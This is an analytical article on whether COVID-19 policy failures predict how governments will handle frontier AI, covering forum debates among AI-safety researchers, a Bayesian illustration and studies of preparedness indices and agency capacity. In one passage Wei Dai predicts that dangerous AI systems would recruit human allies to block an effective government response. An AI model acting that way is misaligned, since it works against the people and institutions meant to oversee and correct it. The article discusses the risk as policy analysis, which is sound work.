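# Disanalogies between pandemic response and frontier AI governance

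## How the pandemic became evidence about AI policy

People compare pandemic response with frontier AI governance to forecast whether governments will manage the risks of advanced AI. Experts had warned for years that something like COVID-19 would come, and many governments handled it badly when it did. From 2020 onwards, some people who work on AI safety took that record as evidence of how governments respond to large, unfamiliar dangers, and concluded that they would handle advanced AI badly too. Their critics pointed to disanalogies, which are differences between two cases that weaken or reverse an inference from one to the other. Some of these differences make AI look like an easier problem for governments than a pandemic, while others make it look harder.

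Pandemic response means what governments did to detect, slow and treat COVID-19 once it was spreading, not their earlier preparations or later policies. Much of it consisted of delivery tasks, in which government itself must produce or distribute something, such as test kits, masks or vaccine doses. It also included approval tasks, in which government decides whether others may act, as when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on whether a hospital may use its own test. Governments also closed borders and schools, ordered people to stay at home and paid for vaccine research. All of this draws on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Capacity differs from will, and a lack of either can cause the same test shortage, because a government may be unable to make enough tests or may decide against mass testing. Anyone trying to predict that government's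 next decision has to know the cause of the shortage.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, rules, licences, export controls, reviews and agreements meant to limit their risks. Little of it requires a government to manufacture anything. In rulemaking, an agency writes binding rules under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comment. A US agency that needs to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comment afterwards. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it builds, releases or exports something. Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technology abroad, and are backed by licences and penalties. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security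 (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include AI chips. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.

### Krakovna's comparison and the first objections

The comparison began in an older debate about takeoff, AI-safety researchers' term for the transition from present systems to AI far more capable than people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had defined a slow takeoff in economic terms: world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people expected a slow takeoff to be safer because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used the first months of COVID-19 to question that expectation in *Possible takeaways from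 the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She argued that governments had all the comparable advantages when they faced the virus, and that most of them wasted those advantages.

Krakovna's evidence on learning from experience was SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Countries drew useful lessons from it but failed to adapt them to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. General AI might differ from its weaker predecessors in a comparable way. On warning signs, Western governments had at least a month of warning from the epidemic in China, but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI because the precautions were cheap and the danger tangible, whereas the risk from general AI is harder to see and less well understood. On consensus, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" as late as March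 2020, so a government that wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk appearing to panic. She expected the same with AI, with sceptics dismissing each new advance as not real AI.

Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might be little safer than a fast one unless institutions improved before general AI arrived. She labelled the post fairly speculative and said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly. When she revisited the post after the Omicron variant had appeared, she stood by the analogy. She noted that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because its leaders did not want to "cancel Christmas", but she believed governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers like those they have already met.

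Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time writer on AI risk, saw no reason to expect the improvement her conclusion depended on. He predicted that under the current political system AI risk would become politicised, and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. Competent institutions would then require deep reform of democratic politics. He pointed out that political dysfunction is a well-known problem, so someone would already have applied any easy fix.

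Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, agreed that governments had done worse than they could have, and offered three disanalogies:

- **Novelty.** COVID-19 produced problems of which nobody had recent experience, such as broken supply chains. The underlying causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, would probably stay much the same as systems grew stronger.
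- **Time.** Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but ample if decisions about AI stretch over several years.
- **Prevention.** The hope with AI is to learn from failures in weaker systems and so keep anyone from deploying a dangerous one. The matching test for pandemics would be what governments did before anybody had heard of COVID-19, judged on what they knew then.

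Another forum member objected to Shah's point about novelty, answering that governments had failed at straightforward, well-understood tasks. Krakovna added that anyone expecting a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment. Shah conceded that failures on known problems undercut his point about novelty, but he kept his points about time and prevention. Krakovna contested prevention too, since governments can reduce contact with virus-carrying animals and tighten laboratory safety. Shah granted that such measures make pandemics less likely but doubted that they could eliminate them. He also qualified his point about time, saying that a slow build-up of AI risk might never produce the crisis mode in which governments decide quickly. He still put the probability of extinction under a slow takeoff below 80 per cent, and probably below 50, because people could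 coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought Krakovna had matched the pandemic to the wrong scenario. In his view, COVID-19 resembled a fast takeoff, since the virus had lain dormant until early 2020 and then changed everything at once. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing a lot of economic work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars are to anyone who goes outside. The severity of COVID-19 was never that obvious, because it took months of careful data analysis to establish that the disease was worse than seasonal flu, and because it mainly killed the old, whose deaths people tend to discount.

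Krakovna replied that what governments did in 2020, once the threat was apparent, is evidence about an AI takeoff lasting months, while their general readiness before 2020 is evidence about one lasting years. This distinction matters for what came later because a government can prepare badly and respond well, or the reverse, so the two records may support different forecasts about AI. She also doubted that visibility would help as much as Barnett supposed, since someone with a robot in the kitchen might reason that it had never tried to take over the world and conclude that the worries were overblown.

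### Incompetence or caution

In September 2021 the argument moved from takeoff speeds to the quality of government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, debated Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance. In the transcript, Yudkowsky said that governments would at best respond with the kind of cooperation through which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, including the direct line between their leaders. He thought that present governments could no longer manage even that, and that they would most likely not react at all before anybody died, just as they had not prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before borrowers began to default.

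Even if governments did react, he asked, what rule of thumb would have let anyone predict that the US would respond to a major pandemic by having the FDA ban hospitals from running their own COVID tests? The best he had found was that government will respond with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", doing the wrong thing in some specific way that nobody can predict.

Ngo instead concluded from the same events that governments are "very willing to restrict" new technologies, and will bear enormous costs to do so even when the chance of serious harm is small. If he is right, the pandemic should encourage people who want governments to restrict AI. Yudkowsky called this reading absurdly optimistic and said it did not fit the facts. The hospital tests were well established, so the FDA was not protecting the public from a new technology, and the official tests from the Centers for Disease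 Control and Prevention were themselves giving bad results. Nor had the pandemic led to an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous), as it should have if governments were that wary of new technology.

Ngo replied that he had offered his version to show that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation from among several, not as a forecast. He asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted the lockdowns or even realised they were an option. Ngo later extended his case to nuclear power, genetic engineering and geoengineering, where he saw strong forces impeding useful work, but he did not conclude that states would ban every dangerous technology.

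Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on gain-of-function research, since a consistently cautious state would have restricted it first. But Ngo's reading still has some force. Officials failed on testing by withholding permission, which is disastrous when lives depend on getting new tests quickly. The same habit would do less damage, and might do some good, in an agency whose job is to hold back dangerous AI models. If the problem was instead general incompetence, officials would be as likely to approve a dangerous model as to block it.

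Later that month Ngo tried to put the disagreement on a scale of how much "competent power" governments, chiefly the American one, had applied to past problems. The scale ran from bans on chemical and biological weapons at the bottom, through COVID-19, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change and the Apollo programme, to the two world wars at the top. He guessed that the United States and China could keep any other country from taking the lead in AI with about as much effort as the weapons bans took, and that enforcing a limit on the autonomy of AI systems would take about as much as the fight against climate change. He expected governments and wider society to put as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID-19, and thought it plausible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change.

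Yudkowsky answered that holding other countries back would take something closer to the First World War. He argued that states gave up chemical weapons because people found them awful and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment, and that neither is true of AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the draft, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban, but noted that the most advanced chips all come from one global supply chain. This changed Yudkowsky's view somewhat. He now thought controlling chips might need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, rather than the Second as he had previously assumed. Ngo, on reflection, thought the efforts required were too large to justify his initial optimism about governance.

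When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Ngo used nuclear weapons as an example. He argued that if Yudkowsky had been alive in the 1930s and been told how the next eighty years would go, he would have called the story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, but noted that nuclear weapons did not earn their owners more and more money up to some unmarked point at which the atmosphere caught fire. He expected AI to follow roughly that pattern, with profits rising until disaster struck.

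People less pessimistic than Yudkowsky also adjusted their views. Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that he had been "50-50" in 2019 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a novel problem with very large stakes, and that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence. This is a modest version of the inference, in which the pandemic shifts the estimate but doesn't settle it.

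### The practice run

Much of the remaining optimism about governments rested on the idea of a warning shot, a harmful event short of the worst case that shows a risk is real and might prompt action. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued against that hope in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, which he posted on 6 October 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI-safety community debates. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to do all they could to make government sane about biological risk because this was "a practice-run for AI", but he now judged that the practice run had failed.

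He argues from an easier case to a harder one. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, about as clear a warning as anyone could ask for. Gain-of-function research was sustained by little more than public grants and the interest of a handful of researchers, so governments could have ended much of it by withdrawing their funding. They kept funding it and put no serious money into measures that would help, such as vaccine infrastructure. AI is harder to restrict because it has enormous economic forces behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is murkier and more abstract. He concludes that a government that cannot restrict gain-of-function research after a pandemic will not manage to restrict AI.

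Soares had heard two defences of continued hope. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that sensible advisers were still too junior to be heard but would have risen by the time AI became urgent. He had some sympathy with this second view but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He thought it was up to the optimists to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

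In the most direct reply, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the thing it does well is objectively harder. COVID-19 was only one example, he argued, so it could not be overwhelming evidence. He put the resulting hope at perhaps ten per cent and asked for cases in which governments had acted sanely on problems that looked harder than the pandemic. Others suggested the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the taboo on chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which would explain most of that list and is a bad sign for AI. The exception is nuclear weapons, which many states had strong reasons to want. A commenter called Mau argued that restraining their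 spread had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, and that this alone disproves the rule that failure at an easy task guarantees failure at a hard one.

Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, broadly agreed with Soares but listed reasons to expect AI to go differently. Some of the measures people wanted already had a standard template. The US government was already spending heavily on computing, imposing sanctions on China and considering the break-up of large technology companies, and the European Union already exported its internet regulation to the rest of the world. Asking officials to do more of what they know how to do may be easier than asking them to stop a kind of grant they have made for years. Chan also thought that government took AI more seriously than COVID-19 as a national security matter, and that AI was less politicised. On 7 October, the day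 after Soares posted, BIS illustrated the point about templates by announcing broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

None of this shows that governments would act well. One commenter, quanticle, asked what good it does to frame AI as a national-security threat if that leads the United States to build an uncontrollable AI first in order to beat China. Another, ChristianKl, warned that breaking up technology companies would intensify the race between their successors, whereas a merged company with no rivals could do more safety work. Chan's claim that AI was less politicised described 2022, while Wei Dai's forecast was about what would happen once AI risk mattered more.

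Commenters also disagreed about how much the pandemic had tested as a practice run for AI policy. Soares wrote of "valiant effort", but one reader could not name a single effective-altruist project aimed at banning gain-of-function research. If few people campaigned for a ban, its absence is weak evidence of how governments respond to campaigns. Vaniver, another commenter, saw the lack of effort as a reason for doubt, asking why the movement should be expected to do well on AI if it would not try for so obvious a policy. Mau accepted that failure at an apparently easy task is some evidence about harder ones, but called that a much weaker claim than that policy probably cannot deliver. Fabian Schimpf suggested that governments had seen no warning shot, because the accepted account was that the virus came from animals. Oliver Habryka expected a similar response to AI accidents, with people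 blaming an evil chief executive and drawing no general lesson about AI.

Shah and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger questioned the focus on governments. Both thought a warning shot would matter mainly by changing what AI companies do, for instance by leading them to put more work into alignment. If they are right, warning shots could be valuable even if Soares is right about governments.

MIRI's practical advice has since changed. Its *The Problem* now says that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of MIRI's technical governance team, sets out research questions for governing AI (this is Peter Barnett, not Krakovna's critic). One can hold a low opinion of governments and still campaign for government action if the alternatives look worse. Meanwhile, the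 gain-of-function comparison has entered general politics, where it is used to draw a different lesson. *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites Washington's funding of such research without adequate safeguards as a reason for government to ask the same questions about AI now.

### The argument, premise by premise

No single author stated the inference in exactly this form, but its parts are these.

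1. **Governments failed at the pandemic.** The examples come from three different periods. Krakovna relied mostly on missed preparation, Yudkowsky on the response itself, and Soares on policy afterwards. *Emergency delivery, approval decisions and rulemaking* examines the response, and *Does more time produce better policy?* examines what followed it.
2. **The failure shows a general incapacity.** The argument needs this step because the FDA will not be regulating AI. Kokotajlo denied it outright, and Ngo's reading replaces incapacity with excessive caution. The evidence is in *Does competence at one government task predict competence at another?*
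3. **AI governance needs the same capacity and is at least as hard.** *Emergency delivery, approval decisions and rulemaking* compares the kinds of work involved. For the difficulty, see *Does more time produce better policy?*, *Agencies, legal powers and national-security framing* and *Public attention, party politics and lobbying*.
4. **So expect governments to fail at AI, and favour technical work over policy.** *Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026* and *Licensing and government review of frontier models* check the forecast against what governments have done. The preference for technical work needs one more assumption, that such work can succeed without government help, and *What the pandemic record supports about AI governance* returns to it.

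## Does competence at one government task predict competence at another?

The inference from COVID-19 to AI assumes that governments have something like a general level of competence. If they do, a government that handled the pandemic badly will probably handle AI badly too, even through different agencies, because those agencies share things like political leaders or the quality of their staff. The rival hypothesis is that competence varies by task and agency, in which case the pandemic response is weak evidence about the officials who will deal with AI. Hardly anyone holds either view entirely. A state that cannot pay its police is unlikely to run a good drug regulator, yet every state does some things much better than others. The disagreement is about how much of a government's performance comes from what its agencies share.

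It also matters whether a government failed because it was unable to act or because it was unwilling. A government that was unable should fail again at tasks that need the same skills, money or powers, however much politicians care about them, while an unwilling one should fail again wherever officials face similar incentives, even if the task is easy. Gain-of-function research, the easy case in Soares's argument, is mostly an example of unwillingness, since an agency that awards grants can stop awarding them. The continued funding shows what officials and scientists wanted, but it is poor evidence about whether the US government could enforce a limit on AI if it wanted one. It still gives a reason for pessimism, because if officials kept paying for risky research because they valued the results, they have a much stronger motive to permit AI, which is worth far more money.

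Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that laboratories, plans and trained staff are necessary for a good response but achieve little unless political leaders use them and the public trusts those leaders. A country can therefore have all these resources and still respond badly.

### How far one failure should move a forecast

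An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the pandemic can add to a forecast about AI. Let "general" mean that the government is weak across the board and fails at any large task with probability 0.9. Let "task-specific" mean that each task is a separate matter, with a 0.5 chance of failure. Someone who starts at even odds between these hypotheses puts the probability of failure on AI at

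0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The government then fails at COVID-19. Under Bayes' rule, each hypothesis gains or loses credibility according to how strongly it predicted that failure, so the probability of "general" becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

and the forecast of failure on AI becomes

0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

Despite the scale of the disaster, the forecast moves only slightly. Failure was fairly likely under both hypotheses, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. With these failure probabilities, the forecast moves by no more than six percentage points whatever the starting odds. Most of the pessimism in the final figure predates the pandemic.

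The result is more sensitive to how hard the task was. Suppose pandemic response was easy, so that a government with merely uneven abilities would have failed at it with probability 0.2. The probability of "general" then rises to about 0.82 and the forecast of failure on AI to about 0.83, a move more than twice as large. This is why the early forum arguments about difficulty mattered. People who said governments had failed at straightforward, well-understood tasks were in effect arguing for the 0.2, while Shah's original point about novelty supported a higher number.

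The COVID-19 failures over tests, masks, borders and public messages give a pessimist less support than the same number of independent failures would, because the same few agencies made these mistakes in the same weeks, under the same leaders and with the same information. A single misjudgement, such as believing that the virus was not yet spreading at home, could lead to slow testing, thin stockpiles and late distancing. Anyone who knows about the slow testing should then expect the other two under either hypothesis, so they hardly help to choose between the hypotheses. Three failures that were independent under each hypothesis would raise the forecast to about 0.84, even with the harder version of the task, but if one error caused all three, the forecast stays at 0.76.

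Independent evidence would have to come from other decades, agencies and kinds of work, and it would have to include successes. People picked the pandemic as a test case partly because it went so badly, so it is unrepresentative of what governments do.

### Do well-governed countries do well at everything?

If competence is general, a country that governs well in one field should tend to govern well in others. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators fit that pattern. Countries that score well on one of the six dimensions, which include government effectiveness, regulatory quality and control of corruption, generally score well on the rest. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the indicators combine the judgements of experts, businesses and households, and a person who thinks well of a country tends to rate everything about it favourably. Rich countries may also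 look well governed because they are rich. A better test would use an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the government.

COVID-19 deaths gave researchers a way to test an earlier measure of preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and ranked the United States first. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that the index agreed closely with the World Health Organization's own preparedness assessment, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both correlated poorly with COVID-19 mortality, at 0.31 and 0.37.

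Later work was more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, the better-prepared countries among them had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the relationship had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).

Such reversals arise partly because well-prepared countries count their dead more completely and tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows both effects. A 10 per cent higher index score was associated with a 3 per cent higher reported death rate 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for missing data turned this into a 7 per cent lower rate, and correcting for age as well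 increased the reduction to about 10 per cent, though the uncertainty range just reached zero.

The best evidence for a general factor comes from *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which studied 183 countries. It divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) by the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. Higher overall scores on the index went with lower ratios, at a correlation of −0.39. Government effectiveness, a much more general measure of how well a state makes and carries out policy of any kind, had a stronger correlation of −0.60, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for national income. Correlations were weaker for specific health capacities, at −0.14 for laboratory strength and −0.03 for emergency response operations.

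These results depend heavily on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association between excess deaths and the overall index disappeared. Only the "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, was still associated with lower mortality. Some of the paper's authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

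Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also used IHME's estimates, in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, but reached a less favourable verdict. They compared 177 countries after adjusting for conditions such as age, altitude, climate and income, and found that none of the preparedness indices had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust and lower corruption were associated with fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent. Most of the variation between countries remained unexplained.

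The finding about trust complicates any inference from pandemic response to AI governance, because pandemic outcomes depend on societies as well as governments. A lockdown needs millions of people to comply, while a rule about frontier models needs compliance from only a handful of companies, so trust between neighbours matters much less for AI governance.

Islands complicate the comparison further. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their 2025 analysis, which used pre-pandemic scores and treated 47 islands separately from 142 other jurisdictions. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted lower mortality even after they controlled for income and corruption. A place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher, and the model explained 48 per cent of the variation. Among islands, the score did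 not predict mortality. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, apparently because they could close their borders. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, often cited as examples of competent government, all had this advantage.

Researchers still disagree about how to account for national wealth, and members of Bollyky's team have criticized earlier work on that point in print. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, divided 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. They conclude that preparedness scores mostly indicate a country's broader structural capacity. Each group is small, so the study could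 have missed a modest effect, but the pattern fits a general factor that distinguishes rich states from poor ones better than it distinguishes among rich ones.

The second comparison matters more for frontier AI because much of the argument is about the United States. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, in the New England Journal of Medicine, points out that the top-ranked country had a COVID-19 death rate more than twice the global average. The United States looks worse in that comparison partly because it counts its deaths well and has many old people. But it still ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on the fairer measure that Ledesma and colleagues used. They attribute this to states pursuing different strategies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. A general score had not identified these weaknesses in advance, so there is little reason to expect one to identify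 weaknesses in American AI policy.

### Differences between agencies

National averages conceal a lot of variation within each state. A 2012 comparison of Latin American countries by the political scientist Daniel Gingerich found that bureaucratic capacity varied more between organisations within a country than between countries. The classic case is Brazil, where scholars have long described a federal government with a few excellent agencies, surrounded by many others in which politicians hand out jobs to supporters.

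Bersch, Praca and Taylor (2017), in *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State*, mapped those islands using records on more than 326,000 civil servants, which avoids the trouble with opinion ratings. Taylor, in *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, explains how they scored the 95 most significant federal agencies. They measured capacity by the share of staff in core or expert careers, length of service, pay, and the number of staff borrowed from elsewhere. They measured autonomy by how many of an agency's political appointees and ordinary civil servants belonged to a party. They also calculated partisan dominance, the share of employees who belonged to the agency's strongest party.

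The three scores correlated only weakly. An agency could have skilled, long-serving staff and still be full of party members, so a single level of "quality" cannot describe even one agency. Low capacity, low autonomy and a dominant party were each associated with more newspaper reports of corruption. The study is of limited use here because it measures who works in an agency, not how well the agency does its job.

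It is also hard to predict which agencies will perform well. Brazil gave its regulatory agencies more power and scope than its other agencies, on the theory that independent regulators perform better. *Does quantity mean quality?*, which uses a survey with more than 3,200 respondents, did not find the expected gains in capacity and performance.

The closest US equivalent is a 2014 survey sent to political appointees and senior career managers across the executive branch, 24 per cent of whom responded. Some respondents rated the skill of other agencies' workforces from 1 to 5. *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, 2018) combines these ratings using a statistical model that adjusts for harsh and lenient raters and gives more weight to people who had worked with the agency. Its estimates for 159 agencies vary widely, with the Federal Reserve,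 the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Institutes of Health near the top, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Transportation Security Administration near the bottom.

These are reputations, and the researchers say they cannot show that the perceptions are accurate. Still, senior officials who work with these agencies every day think that skill varies across the US government. If they are roughly right, a forecast about AI should start from the agency that will do the work. BIS operates under the same president and Congress as the FDA but has different staff and a different job.

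An agency's reputation is also an unreliable guide to how it will handle new tasks. Richardson and colleagues used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as their example of an agency to which a conservative politician might delegate decisions because of its expertise. A few years later, the agency's early COVID-19 tests gave bad results. Competence may therefore vary by task within an agency as well as between agencies. Anyone who cites an office's strong record as grounds for optimism about its handling of AI needs to show that the record includes the kind of work AI will require.

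### When a comparison between fields is informative

AI researchers have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss this literature because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not need the fields to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts that analysts can adapt, such as deterrence, and examples of failures to avoid. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

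Predicting how a government will perform is more demanding than any of these. Two of Hatz's examples suggest when such predictions can work. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson that rivals will refuse a deal that locks in one country's lead applies easily to AI, because the Soviet Union's reason for refusing did not depend on anything specific to uranium. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency rest on a weaker analogy, because the agency's inspectors track physical material, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Several of the works Hatz reviewed therefore recommend monitoring AI chips instead.

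Performance at one government task helps predict performance at another when the cause of the earlier outcome is also present in the new case. Overall resemblance between the tasks is a poor substitute. For example, a laboratory fault that ruined a batch of test kits during the pandemic has no obvious counterpart in AI licensing, but leaders who ignored experts because their warnings were politically inconvenient could obviously ignore warnings about AI for the same reason.

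Hatz also repeats a warning from historians in this literature that there was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened. The pandemic allows more comparison, because nearly 200 governments faced the same virus at about the same time. The variation among them was the subject of a forum exchange on whether COVID-19 should make people despair about AI.

One commenter there argued that a bad response to AI is not inevitable, citing the sensible early pandemic responses of Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland. The commenter estimated that a good early response was only one to two standard deviations better than the median. If performance follows a bell curve, that puts it somewhere between the top sixth and the top fortieth of governments, which is unusual but well within reach. However, three of the five are island countries, so geography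 probably explains some of that success.

The commenter then listed what seemed to have made the difference, and judged how each factor would apply to AI:

- **Advice.** In some countries, a person with a good understanding of what to do had reached an advisory position by the time politicians panicked. The commenter thought this could go better with AI.
- **Experience of SARS.** This helped with COVID-19 and is irrelevant to AI.
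- **Trust.** What counted was how far people trusted institutions compared with the wisdom of their neighbours. This could change in either direction before AI becomes urgent.
- **Technological capacity.** The commenter expected this, too, to go better with AI.
- **Ability to govern.** By this the commenter meant carrying out many things in a short time, and again thought it could improve or get worse.

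The ability to govern is the same as the general factor, and trust also affects most of what a government does. The other three are specific to the problem. On this account, the pandemic record contains some information about AI, but much of what separated good performers from bad ones either will not matter or will have to be assessed again. The optimism about advice is the weakest item. An adviser with the right ideas has to be in the right office when the leader is ready to listen, which is partly luck, and experts on AI disagree about the danger much more than epidemiologists disagreed about whether viruses spread.

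Another participant objected that the argument assumes AI is about as hard as COVID-19, when the pandemic was easier in several ways: people could picture the danger, masks and closed borders were cheap and effective, the virus could not plan against its opponents, and it raised fewer divisive questions. If the median government still failed, a government one or two standard deviations better might also fail at AI. The first commenter disputed part of this, saying that many people understood infection well enough but badly misjudged exponential growth, and that some policymakers grasped it only after a year, with the help of an educational game. The commenter added that COVID-19 did not threaten states themselves and sometimes increased their power, whereas AI might visibly endanger them, which would affect their will to act much more than their capacity.

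### The case for a general factor

The strongest argument for a general factor begins with what agencies have in common. In the United States, the president chooses the heads of the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Commerce Department. Congress writes their laws and sets their budgets, and broadly the same civil-service rules govern whom they can hire and what they can pay. A fault in any of these affects every agency. Some of the people are also the same, since Donald Trump was president in 2020 and is president again in 2026.

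The studies of agencies do not fully answer this argument, because they mostly describe normal times. The Federal Reserve and the Bureau of Indian Affairs can differ greatly in how well they do their daily work. But when something urgent and unfamiliar cuts across departments, decisions move up to the White House and Congress, and the quality of the agency below matters less. Two of the American problems that Ledesma and colleagues identified, divergent state strategies and mixed messages, were failures of coordination rather than of any agency's expertise. A crisis over AI would send decisions to the same small group. On this view, competence can be specific to each agency in ordinary work but carry over from one emergency to another, and emergencies are what people who fear AI mostly worry about.

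This is a good argument, but common institutions can help one part of government and badly harm another. Slow hiring and limited pay do the most damage in agencies that need rare and expensive skills, so they may hurt an AI regulator more than a health department. The effect of autonomy also varies between agencies. Stanford CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy* describes research by Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama, who separated an agency's independence from its discretion and tested both, mainly with survey data from Brazilian bureaucrats. They warn against giving every agency the same level of autonomy.

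The cross-country figures allow a rough estimate of how well a government's performance in a pandemic would predict its performance on AI. Suppose that each has a correlation of 0.6 with general government effectiveness, about the size that Ledesma and colleagues found for COVID-19 deaths, and that nothing else links them. The correlation between the two would then be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so a government one standard deviation below average on the pandemic would be expected to be about a third of a standard deviation below average on AI. The figure of 0.6 for AI is a guess, and the one for COVID-19 comes from the more favourable set of mortality estimates. The link is probably weaker among rich countries alone.

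This calculation predicts only how governments compare with one another. The best could still fail if AI is hard enough to govern, and mediocre ones could succeed if a few simple measures are enough. Someone who expects every government to fail because AI is too hard to govern does not need premise 2. Their argument depends on what governing AI would require, and a poor response to COVID-19 adds little support unless the work is similar.

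## Emergency delivery, approval decisions and rulemaking

Some of the most cited American failures in the 2020 pandemic response, including the one Yudkowsky raised with Ngo, were decisions about what to permit. An AI licensing office would do much the same kind of work. People who discount the pandemic as evidence about AI often say that it tested governments at crisis operations, such as making test kits and moving supplies, whereas AI governance consists mostly of writing rules and granting permission. They are roughly right about AI governance, but they leave out much of what governments did in the pandemic.

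### Kinds of government work

In a 2014 article for the London School of Economics, the public administration scholars Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich distinguish four capacities that any policy area needs. Delivery capacity is the ability to make things happen at the front line, such as posting letters or teaching children. Regulatory capacity is the ability to monitor, inspect and enforce. Coordination capacity is the ability to bring actors together when no single one has authority. Analytical capacity is the ability to interpret information and assess where things are heading. A government can also buy any of these from companies or charities.

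The 2008 financial crisis is an example of weak regulatory capacity. Regulators and banks both knew little about new financial products, few people questioned whether the banks were able or willing to follow the rules, and politicians wanted light regulation. All of this could easily be true of AI, so the years before 2008 may be a better guide to how AI regulation would fail than the pandemic response in 2020.

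The categories overlap. A later LSE article divides regulation itself into similar parts, one of which is delivery, meaning the ability to organise the regulatory process. An approval office with too few reviewers therefore has a delivery problem, even though it produces no goods.

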